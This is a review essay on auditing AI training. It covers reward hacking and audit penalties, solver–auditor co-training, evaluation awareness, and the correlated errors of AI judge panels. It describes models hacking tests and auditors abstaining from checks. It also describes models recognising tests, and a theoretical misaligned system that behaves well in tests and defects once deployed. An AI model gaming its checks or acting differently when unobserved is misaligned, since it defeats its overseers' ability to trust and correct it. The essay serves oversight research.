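Much of the failure came from the penalty being too small. With random audits of single answers in LeetCode, a hack had a 67% chance of earning 3.5 and a 33% chance of earning −2.5. The average was 1.52, three times the reward for an ordinary failure. In Countdown-Code, where passing earned 1.2, failing 0.2 and a caught hack −0.8, a hack would have averaged 0.64 under the same kind of audit. Hacking was still worth more than failing, just as tax evasion pays in the basic model of tax audits when fines are too small for the audit rate. In LeetCode, a caught hack would have had to earn about −5.6 for hacking to be worth no more on average than failing.

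The targeted rule used the same penalty but concentrated it on the groups where hacking offered the largest gain. Similarly, police with too few patrols to cover ten roads can still slow traffic on four of them. The targeted rule still needs a large enough budget, though. At 10% of passing answers, it left 40% and 45% hacks in two LeetCode runs, while 20% was enough to suppress them.

Li and colleagues tried to make up for the 10% budget with a much heavier penalty of −11.5. Hacks fell to 2% of answers about halfway through the run, then rose to 10% by the end and to about 45% soon after training resumed. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a large penalty, because one very low reward also increases the standard deviation. In a group of 16, no answer can be more than 3.75 standard deviations below the average, however large its penalty.

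In a group with only hacks and ordinary failures, any reward below 0.5 reverses the push almost completely. A run with a penalty of −0.25 and the usual 33% budget also suppressed hacking. When Li and colleagues instead multiplied the change in the push by 3.1, after the division, the 10% budget was enough to suppress hacking in a single run with 456 audits. A developer who wants to compensate for rare audits in this kind of training therefore has to scale the update, since a larger penalty may have little effect.

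### Making random audits stand for the others

Another way to compensate for rare audits is to count each caught hack more heavily, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does with tax corrections. If *p* is the audit probability and *c* the intended reward for a hack, a caught hack receives

*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*.

In Countdown-Code, an audited hack receives a reward of 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. The average reward for a hack is then 0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−5.94) = −0.8, the same as if the developer had audited every answer. The correction is unbiased in this sense, and it gives hacking a negative average reward even when audits are random.

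It did reduce hacking to below 1% in all three Countdown-Code runs. But the resulting models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with the targeted rule on a similar number of audits. Part of the gap came from answers that hit the length limit, but among finished answers the gap was still 4.5 to 5.9 points.

Li and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in these runs because it would have biased the correction. Suppose a group of eight contains four hacks and an audit catches one of them. The −5.94 lowers the group's average so far that the three uncaught hacks are above it, and training strengthens them. In a run that kept the division, 19% of late answers were hacks. The targeted rule was also 9.4 and 14.0 points ahead of the reweighted audits in two further runs without the division, so its lead doesn't come from this difference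 in method.

A correction by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoids the problem by working on whole groups. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer audits a random group, calculates how the audit changes the push on each answer, and divides that change by the group's audit probability. On average, this gives the same update as auditing everything, even when the calculation includes the standard deviation. In Countdown-Code, the correction left a hacking rate of between 0.35% and 2.19%, with the loss of accuracy already described. In LeetCode, it suppressed hacking in two runs out of three, left a rate of 3.4% in the third, and had no detectable effect on accuracy. But accuracy in LeetCode barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so that comparison could easily have missed a loss.

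Full audits caused no such loss in Countdown-Code, so the loss seems to come from the randomness of the audits and from how they are spread over groups. In one run, Li and colleagues kept the group correction but gave groups with fewer passes a higher audit probability. This recovered 6.8 points of accuracy and left the model 1.2 points behind the targeted rule. The run used 1,498 audits, which excludes the 5,250 strong checks Li and colleagues had used to help choose the probabilities.

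Li and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Moya and colleagues' correction, and hacks rose to 65% of answers. They had to adapt it because the original ruined their model in a single step, and the mathematical guarantee did not apply to the adapted version. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original method, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in Moya and colleagues' own language model experiment.

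### Sending audits to the opposite groups

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch* (2026), recommends auditing groups with *more* passing answers. They worked with a fixed collection of attempted software repairs and did not train a model. They wanted to estimate, with as little random error as possible, the training signal that the full tests would have given. A group with many passing answers has more results that the full tests could overturn, which may be why leaving it out makes their estimate less certain.

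Estimation is a different aim from stopping hacks, just as measuring the tax gap is different from collecting unpaid tax. The best groups to audit for estimation may also depend on the data. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the random error in Countdown-Code, groups with fewer passes got higher probabilities.

### Where the theory failed to predict training

Li and colleagues' theory describes a single update, but hacking develops over many. To test whether the theory could predict a whole run, they calculated the total push on hacks at the start, with each audit rule in place. They predicted that hacks would fall below 2% of answers if the total was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive. The predictions were correct for 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded predictions for 16 of the runs beforehand, and 13 of those were correct. The other three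 of these runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%.

That is a good record, but Li and colleagues didn't compare it with a simpler forecast, such as always predicting that the targeted rule would work and that random audits with the reflected penalty would fail. That forecast would also have been right in most of the main comparisons.

How strongly a rule was calculated to reduce hacks was a poor guide to which rule would work best. Li and colleagues designed a rule that audited only part of each group and, by their calculation, pushed hacks down harder than the targeted rule did. But in a LeetCode run that started from a later point in the unaudited training, with a budget of 20%, the final hack rate was 48% under this rule and 31% under the targeted rule. They couldn't identify the cause.

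The 31% also contrasts with the result from the earlier starting point, where the same targeted rule and budget suppressed hacking almost completely. A possible explanation is that hacks had already spread to groups where most answers pass, which the rule audits last. Similarly, in the runs that gave caught hacks the failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passing answers rose from about half to over 80%. Developers may therefore need to start auditing early, although this comparison rests on very few runs.

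The strong check in both environments was also reliable and practical to run on every answer. This made it possible to measure the results, but audits are normally needed because no such check is available. A strong check that makes mistakes could be a particular problem for a rule that audits whole groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight answers and found that a checker's errors within a group are related. If a strong check wrongly accepts one hack, it may accept similar ones in the same group, much as two radiologists can miss the same faint tumour.

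### Why the two experiments disagree about targeting

Wang and colleagues found that random and targeted audits improved their model by about the same amount per audit. Their experiment differed from Li and colleagues' in several ways that could explain this.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A score higher than the answer's quality justifies | Passing the weak check without solving the task |
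| Trigger for a targeted audit | Two proxies disagree by more than a fixed amount | Few answers in the group pass |
| Penalty | Grows with the size of the fault | Fixed |
| Training rule | Compares rewards with a group average | Usually also divides by the standard deviation |
| Main measure | Preferences of two judge models | Share of hacks, and accuracy |

The penalty probably matters most. Wang and colleagues set theirs high enough that inflating the score brought no net gain on average, even under random audits. Li and colleagues' fixed penalty left a net gain from hacking when audits were random. When they scaled the penalty up to match the audit rate in Countdown-Code, random audits suppressed hacking. Both experiments therefore show that random audits can work with a suitable penalty. With such a penalty, targeting the audits gave a clearly better model only in Countdown-Code.

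The triggers also select for different things. A large disagreement between two proxies suggests that an answer has a fault, but it doesn't show how much training would strengthen that answer. If all eight answers to a prompt have equally inflated scores, the inflation gives none of them an advantage, so auditing one corrects a fault that training wasn't rewarding. Li and colleagues' rule avoids auditing such groups. Wang and colleagues' targeted rule may have used some of its audits on them, which would have made it look no better than chance.

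The type of fault could also matter. An answer either is a hack or isn't, so a few well-chosen audits can stop hacking from earning extra reward overall. Scores can be inflated by any amount, and almost all of them may be slightly inflated, which would make the choice of answers to audit less important. Dividing by the standard deviation is a less likely explanation, because Li and colleagues' targeted rule also suppressed hacking without that division in three Countdown-Code runs.

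A direct test would compare random audits with both triggers in the same environment. Each rule would get the same number of completed audits, with a penalty large enough to make faults unprofitable under random selection. Wang and colleagues' tasks have no passing answers to count, but a developer could audit the answers whose proxy scores are furthest above their group's average. If that rule produced better answers than random audits over enough runs, that would show that auditing where faults gain most also helps with graded scores. If the advantage disappeared in Li and colleagues' environments too, their result would mostly reflect a penalty too small to make faults unprofitable under random audits.

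## When the checker is trained too, and when the model can tell it is being checked

In both training experiments, the strong check was a test or model that training did not change. A developer could instead train a second model to do the checking. That costs less than paying experts, and the checker may keep improving along with the model it checks. But training also rewards the checker, which may get the most reward by reporting nothing.

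Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained such a pair, a solver and an auditor, on programming problems. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either abstains or writes one test that a faulty program should fail.

### Why a better solver makes auditing less worthwhile

Agarwal and colleagues start with a simple model of the two sets of rewards. Suppose training gives the solver an extra gain *g* for a wrong but persuasive answer, and the solver loses *D* if an audit exposes it. If *q* is the audit rate, training favours sound answers when

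*qD* − *g* > 0.

The auditor earns *v* for catching a wrong answer, pays *c* for every audit, and pays a further *w* if the answer was sound after all. If a share *s* of answers is sound, an audit is worth on average

(1 − *s*)*v* − *sw* − *c*.

This falls as *s* rises, so the auditor has less to gain from looking when the solver does well. The two sides are in balance when both expressions are zero:

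*q* = *g*/*D* and *s* = (*v* − *c*)/(*v* + *w*).

As in the inspection game, a heavier penalty for the solver only leads to fewer audits. The new element is *w*, the auditor's penalty for a false alarm, and raising it lowers the share of sound answers.

Two models in training may never reach this balance. Each learns in small steps, and every step changes which behavior earns the other the most reward, so they can keep cycling through the same behaviors. A developer would also prefer a different outcome, with nearly all answers sound and few audits necessary. No fixed set of rewards in the mathematical model keeps the pair there, because wrong answers become rewarding again when audits are rare. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training, slowly enough for the models to adapt to each set before the next.

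### Eight sets of rewards

Both models started from a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues prepared eight sets of rewards. One pays the solver more for abstaining, for example, and another penalises the auditor more for missing a bug. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with these steps:

1. A controller picks one of the eight sets.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
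3. The pair works on problems kept out of training, and the controller records how well it did.

The controller scores each outcome by how much the developer likes it. A correct program that the auditor lets pass is worth 1, a wrong one that it catches 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. The controller uses a method called Thompson sampling to pick mostly sets with good recent scores but sometimes try others.

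At the start, 61.9% of the solver's outputs on 200 separate test problems were wrong programs. The table shows this share at the end of each of four kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

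Changing the rewards clearly made a difference in this run, but it is less clear that the controller chose them well. It used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Varying the rewards may have helped more than the controller's choices did. A run that switched among the same eight sets at random would test this.

### The auditor that stopped looking

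The run with default rewards came closest to the failure the theory predicts. Partway through, the auditor abstained on 99.7% of the programs it saw, and nearly every error passed without an objection. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had become more competent, so the rewards gave the auditor too little incentive to keep inspecting.

That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of outputs on the test problems were still wrong programs at the end of the run, which left plenty of errors to catch. The auditor's own mistakes may have mattered more. Under the default rewards, it gained 1 point for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an invalid test, but it lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong program. A model that often writes bad tests would do best under those rewards by staying silent, however many errors there were. Gujarat's auditors also had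 little reason to report what they would have found, but that was because the plants they audited were paying them.

### How much of the gain was abstention

A solver can avoid wrong answers by refusing to answer. In a separate run without an auditor, Agarwal and colleagues gave the solver a small reward for abstaining. It then abstained on 97.5% of the test problems. Only 1% of its outputs were wrong programs, but it solved just 1.5% of the problems.

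The solver trained with changing rewards did much better than that, although it also abstained often. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every problem, it got 58% wrong, not much better than the 61.9% at the start. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from declining problems rather than from writing better programs. It chose well which problems to decline, since 86% of its forced answers to them were wrong.

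The same pattern appeared on 400 problems that Agarwal and colleagues used from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems. The solver gave wrong programs for 56.75% of them, compared with 84.0% for the model trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. But it solved fewer problems than that model, and by the developer's own scoring it did worse than the model before any training.

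The scoring is partly responsible. If the auditor catches a share *x* of wrong programs, a wrong program scores 0.5*x* − (1 − *x*) on average, which is more than the 0.1 for an abstention once *x* exceeds about 73%. A solver with a good auditor can therefore score more by guessing than by abstaining, although Agarwal and colleagues say they prefer an abstention to a wrong attempt. They suggest recalibrating the values when the kind of problem changes.

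The main comparison rests on one run for each method. Programming also made answers easy to check, because the researchers could run them against known tests. Another run with a 3-billion-parameter auditor reached an average value of 0.17, well above zero, so the auditor may not need to be as large as the solver.

### Reviewing what the auditor let pass

An auditor that never objects can make a bad solver look good. Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard against this but report no experiment with it. A judge, such as a human expert, reviews every answer the auditor objects to, plus a random sample of the rest. The draw happens after both models have finished, and neither can see it. If the judge finds an error in an answer the auditor passed, both models can lose reward.

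Suppose the auditor objects to 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge reviews those 100 plus 5% of the other 900, or 45. If nine of the 45 are wrong, each stands for 20 errors, by the same reasoning as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The developer would estimate that the auditor missed 180 errors, though with so few reviews the estimate could easily be off by 50. This takes 145 reviews instead of 1,000. She should also not record unreviewed answers as verified.

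The review gives every error some chance of exposure, but that may not be enough to deter errors. If the auditor stays silent, a wrong answer has only a 5% chance of review, so the solver's loss *D* has to be more than 20 times its gain *g*, even with a perfect judge. The auditor can also make things worse by objecting to sound answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 5% of wrong answers and 30% of sound ones reach a judge who rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the sound ones she sees. A wrong answer then has a 4.5% chance of a penalty and a sound one a 6% chance, so a larger penalty would push the solver further towards wrong answers.

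Another way to keep a checker attentive is to plant errors and see whether it reports them. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional planted violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring takes effort. A factory does much the same when it slips known bad parts into an inspector's tray.

### If the model knows when it is being checked

Random audits lose much of their value if the model can predict them. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) set out the condition that nothing the model sees before it acts may reveal whether it will be checked. They say earlier work mostly took this for granted. If something does reveal it, the model can behave well only when it expects a check, as American counties did on the EPA's published monitoring days, and the audits won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

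A developer can meet this condition for a single answer by drawing the audit sample after the model has finished writing. But the model might still learn to tell training and testing from real use. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training by reward can't rule this out. A model that always follows a rule gets the same scores as one that follows it only when somebody might be watching, because every score comes from observed behaviour. A developer can therefore learn from the scores, at most, that the model complies when it might be watched.

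The argument shows that the scores fit both kinds of model, but it doesn't prove that training produces the second kind or establish how much harm that kind would do. If a model can never be sure that nobody is watching, complying whenever somebody might be watching could mean complying nearly all the time. *Norms at a Price* therefore makes it important to know how well a model can tell whether it is being watched.

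### An agent that cannot know whether its task is real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who must decide whether to deploy an AI system whose goals may secretly differ from hers. She can't punish the system, but she can give it any number of tests that look exactly like the real task and erase its memory after each one. The system is informed of this procedure but can never tell whether its current task is a test.

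In each task, the system can do what the developer wants (the good action) or what a misaligned system would prefer (the bad one). Only the real task matters to a misaligned system. There it gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, and it gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it. Suppose she deploys it only after good actions in all *N* tests. Since every task looks the same, the system can only choose one probability *p* of taking the good action, which then applies to all of them. Its expected gain is

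*pᴺ* × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*].

If *p* is 0, it never gets through the tests, and if *p* is 1, it gets through but never does what it wants. The best choice lies in between, at

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 9, this gives the following results.

| Tests | Chance of the good action in each task | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then taking the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
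| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

With more tests, the system behaves better in each one but is less likely to pass them all. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. The uncertainty also leads a misaligned system that passes to usually take the good action in the real task. If the developer gains enough from good actions, she may do better to tolerate a few bad ones in the tests and deploy even a misaligned system. She then has to commit to that policy, because a system that expected to be deployed whatever it did would always take the bad action.

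Screening can still work when a system notices clues, such as a realistic file name, that are more common in real work than in tests. If every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, a developer who runs enough tests can screen out nearly all misaligned systems. This fails if a clue appears only in real work, because a misaligned system could wait for that clue before misbehaving.

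Memory is a more serious problem. If the system remembers its earlier tasks, the developer can try to keep it from knowing how many tests to expect by drawing the number at random. This works as long as she sticks to the number drawn, but she will be tempted to ignore it when it means deploying a system after few tests or none. Chen and colleagues prove that if she can't commit to the draw, testing is no better than deciding from her initial opinion of the system. A misaligned system behaves well until the last possible test and then pursues its own goals, so a clean record doesn't distinguish it from an aligned one.

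Erasing a program's memory is easier than erasing a person's, since a developer can restart the program or run many copies of it. Making the tests look like real work is probably harder. The theory also assumes a system that calculates its best strategy, counting only what happens outside the tests. Chen and colleagues did not test the theory on a language model.

### How well current models recognise tests

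Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from a project by LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, measured it in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary conversations and longer programming sessions. They then asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

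Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so later models may well do better.

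These scores depend on which questions are used and which model wrote the answers in the records of real use. The best questions for one model sometimes worked hardly better than chance on another, and using the same set for all of them could lower a score by up to 0.08. Every model judged records from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and in a separate comparison of six models, differences in which model wrote the answers explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and partly corrected for which model wrote the answers.

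A score of 0.89 is far from perfect recognition, so many tests must still look like real work to these models. The screening result of Chen and colleagues could still hold at that level of awareness if no clue lets a model identify real work with certainty. The benchmark asked models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer when asked may not consider the question during its own work.

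Other evidence comes from models that mention being tested without being asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. These figures may understate awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of cases.

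*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an independent evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Several teams have changed the internal signals that accompany this recognition, and the model's behaviour in safety tests changed too. That suggests it can, at least in the models they studied. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also hide what it can do.

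Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and co-authors in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The gap measures how much a model's willingness to carry out requests depends on whether it thinks it is being observed. The paper also cites a study by Knecht and co-authors, which found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. Most of this research used only English.

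Small gaps are reassuring only if the models believed that nobody was observing them. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that a model that behaves well when it seems unobserved may simply have recognised the test. The paper concludes that no test of behaviour can prove that a model would comply unobserved. I agree, but a developer can still collect useful evidence. Zou's satellite measured the air on days when local officials had no reason to expect a reading. Similarly, a developer could draw a random sample of a model's real work after it is finished and compare the fault rate with the rate in her tests. The model would have no test to recognise, though it might still suspect that someone will read its work later.

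## Which lessons carry over to AI training, and which do not

A developer who audits a random sample of a model's finished work is using the tax agency's method, which depends on assumptions that may not hold for a model. The table shows what the main institutional methods require, and its last row gives a rough verdict for AI training.

| Method | An audit shows the truth | The threat alone changes behaviour | Items are separate | Checkers err independently | Faults add up |
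|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tax audits to measure the tax gap | Needed | – | – | – | Needed |
| Risk scores | Needed | – | – | – | – |
| Letters announcing an audit | – | Needed | – | – | – |
| Accountants' sampling by value | Needed | – | – | Needed | Needed |
| Sampling batches of parts | Needed | – | Partly | – | Needed |
| Two readers for one scan | – | – | – | Needed | – |
| Does it hold in AI training? | Often not | Rarely | No | No | Not for disasters |

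Accountants multiply the risk that a client's controls fail by the risk that their own tests fail, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. Most institutions get only one good chance to inspect each item, but this limit hardly applies to AI developers.

### Can an expert tell whether the work is right?

A tax examiner can compare a return with bank records, but someone reviewing a model's essay or research plan often has nothing to compare it with and has to judge the work itself.

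*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts catch an AI judge's errors. The judge rated teaching videos, and the researchers planted errors among its ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so experts might do better when checking a program or a proof.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. An expert with these error rates would flag 22 of the faulty outputs and 95 sound ones, so four out of five of her objections would be wrong. A simple count of her flags would put the fault rate at 11.7%. A developer who knows both error rates can correct the count:

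(11.7% − 10%) / (44% − 10%) = 5%.

The correction also magnifies chance errors about threefold. With 1,000 outputs, the estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes AI checkers by the same two rates and concludes that high accuracy alone doesn't make a checker useful. For example, if 5% of outputs are faulty, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate.

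Penalties also have less effect when experts are poor at telling faulty answers from sound ones. If the penalty for a flag is *L*, a faulty answer loses on average only 0.34 × *L* more per audit than a sound one. A developer would then need about three times as many audits, or a penalty three times as large, to match the effect of a perfect check. Neither change would help with a kind of fault that experts never notice, and training would reward such faults whenever they raise the score.

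Better tools don't always fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an AI agent's work became more confident without becoming meaningfully more accurate. A second model may not do much better than a person. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing another model's work found 35% to 58% of factual errors, and only 9% to 31% of errors that depended on the context in which someone would use the work.

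The assumption holds much better where a full set of tests can settle the question, as in the programming experiments. Elsewhere, developers should measure their reviewers before relying on them. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for use in companies, treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure or openly assume.

### Training has no audit letter

In Denmark, a letter warning of a possible audit led some people to change their tax returns before any examiner had looked at them. In ordinary training by reward, however, a model changes only when the training procedure applies a reward, so an audit that a developer announces but never carries out has no effect.

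Penalizing a hack on one audited problem can reduce hacks on others, because the same parameters produce all of the model's later answers. This is more like retraining one worker who does every job than deterring many taxpayers. A tax agency can deter people cheaply by making them overestimate the audit rate, but a developer has to pay for enough real audits.

This changes if a model reasons about who will check its work. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents came to expect that a grader would read their transcripts and acted on that belief, although no such check existed.

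*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) tries to use such beliefs deliberately. Its software gives each agent a short record of its budget, bonus terms and next review, much like an audit letter. It also picks audits at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are useless against an agent that games them. But an agent that believes the record might hide its faults better instead of committing fewer. A developer could test this as the Danish agency did, by giving the record to a random half of the agents and auditing both halves equally.

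### One author for every output

A tax examiner who finds one builder's hidden cash learns little about other taxpayers. But in AI training, one model writes every answer. A reviewer who finds that it passed a test by replacing the test function can search all its other answers for the same trick, so a single audit may expose thousands of faults. Factories get a similar benefit when a bad part leads them to the worn tool that made it.

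Faults tend to come in clusters. A random sample of single answers still gives a valid estimate, because the answers are drawn at random. A sample of whole groups, such as all the answers to each chosen prompt, gives the developer less information than its size suggests. Suppose she audits all 16 answers to each of ten prompts, and faults among answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians would divide the 160 audits by 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent audits.

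Change over time is a bigger problem, because Deming's rule for choosing between full inspection and none assumes a stable process, while training deliberately changes the process at every step. A clean sample from Monday's version of a model is therefore weak evidence about Friday's version. Developers can treat each saved version as a new batch and, like the military's inspectors, check more strictly after bad results.

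After training, a model may be more stable than any factory, but its users' requests still change. A model that handles ordinary requests well might fail on every request of some new kind, and those requests might all arrive in one afternoon.

### Why agreement among AI judges proves little

Developers often replace a costly expert with a panel of language models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

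The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual accuracy but made independent errors, their majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but with independent errors they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The formula for clustered samples also shows how many independent votes a panel is worth. With *k* judges and an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the number is

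*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would equal only about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
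| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.2 | 3.5 |

Choosing judge models from different developers only partly reduces the errors they share. In Kohli's main test, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, at 0.53 against 0.34. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation in Kohli's test, to 0.46.

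Some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but the comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answers. Panels can still help, since the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

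Shared errors affect which verdicts an expert should check. Kohli's panel disagreed on 681 pairs and got about 251 of them wrong. It agreed on the other 319 and got about 29 wrong. An expert with time for 100 checks would find about 37 errors by checking only disputed pairs, or about nine by checking only unanimous ones. Disputed pairs are the better place to look for errors, but the expert would also need to check a few unanimous verdicts at random to learn how often the panel is wrong when it agrees.

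Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that several agents working together may repeat an error from one document, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. Human auditors can lose their independence too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI assistance helped 71 auditors explore more ways to attack a shopping assistant, but also made them rely more on the assessments the AI had written.

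### Averages and disasters

Sampling works well for estimating the tax gap because the gap is a sum of many errors. If an AI developer checks 3,000 outputs chosen at random from a million and finds no faults, it can be fairly sure that no more than about 1,000 of the million are faulty. If each faulty output costs $50 to fix, the total is at most about $50,000. But the fault rate is a poor measure of the harm if one of those outputs is a command that erases a hospital's records.

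Small samples put even weaker limits on the possible error rate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to collect results from published research. An auditing agent rechecked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if the agent missed nothing, the figures taken from as many as 9.5% of all papers could include such an error.

Accountants reduce the risk of missing a huge error by checking every balance above a certain size, which they can do because the books list every amount. A model's outputs carry no such measure of the damage they could do, and one short line of code may do the most harm. Developers can partly copy the accountants by having a person approve every action of certain kinds, such as deleting data or sending money, but this protects only against the dangers they thought to list.

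Repeated audits work best against faults that last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the deficiencies she sees. Her chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one year and 69% over three years. If the deficiency caused a disaster in the first month, most of those checks would come too late to prevent it.

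### Running the same model again

US law generally limits the IRS to one inspection of a taxpayer's books for each tax year, but an AI developer can give a saved model the same prompt 300 times. That gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of the model's answers. The developer can also train two copies under different audit rules and compare them. Tax researchers need a government's permission to run a similar experiment and have to wait years for the results.

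Inspectors' mistakes are easier to measure in AI training than in tax audits. The IRS estimates what its examiners miss by comparing examiners who worked on different returns. An AI developer can have five experts judge the same answer without knowing each other's verdicts, and can keep the answer to grade again when better tests exist.

Reruns reveal faults only on prompts someone thought to try, and they can't recreate a live website as it was when an agent changed it. Training the largest models repeatedly costs too much, so most comparisons of audit rules will use small models, which may behave differently from the largest ones.

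### Auditing the staff instead of the model

One proposal avoids several of these problems by auditing people. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether the staff responsible for this work still understand it.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and study it without telling the team. They would then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice, where the team would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person would have to answer adequately on each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior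 beyond what the field already understands.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have its permission to release suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individual employees would not be punished, so they would have less reason to bluff.

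Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of audits with the formula for finding at least one fault:

| Share of work the staff don't understand | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a case | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

A modest number of audits, 17 a quarter, may be enough for a 99% chance of detecting a serious loss of understanding. This assumes that cases are chosen at random and that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors missed half of the failures, they would need 35 audits for the same chance.

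Finding one failure is also weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. Suppose staff at a careful company fail to understand 5% of their work. Seventeen audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. A parts buyer would handle this by tolerating a few defects in a sample. If it took three failures to trigger a wider investigation, the careful company would avoid an investigation 95% of the time, while a company with a 25% failure rate would avoid it only 16% of the time. Each team that failed an audit would still have to fix its own work.

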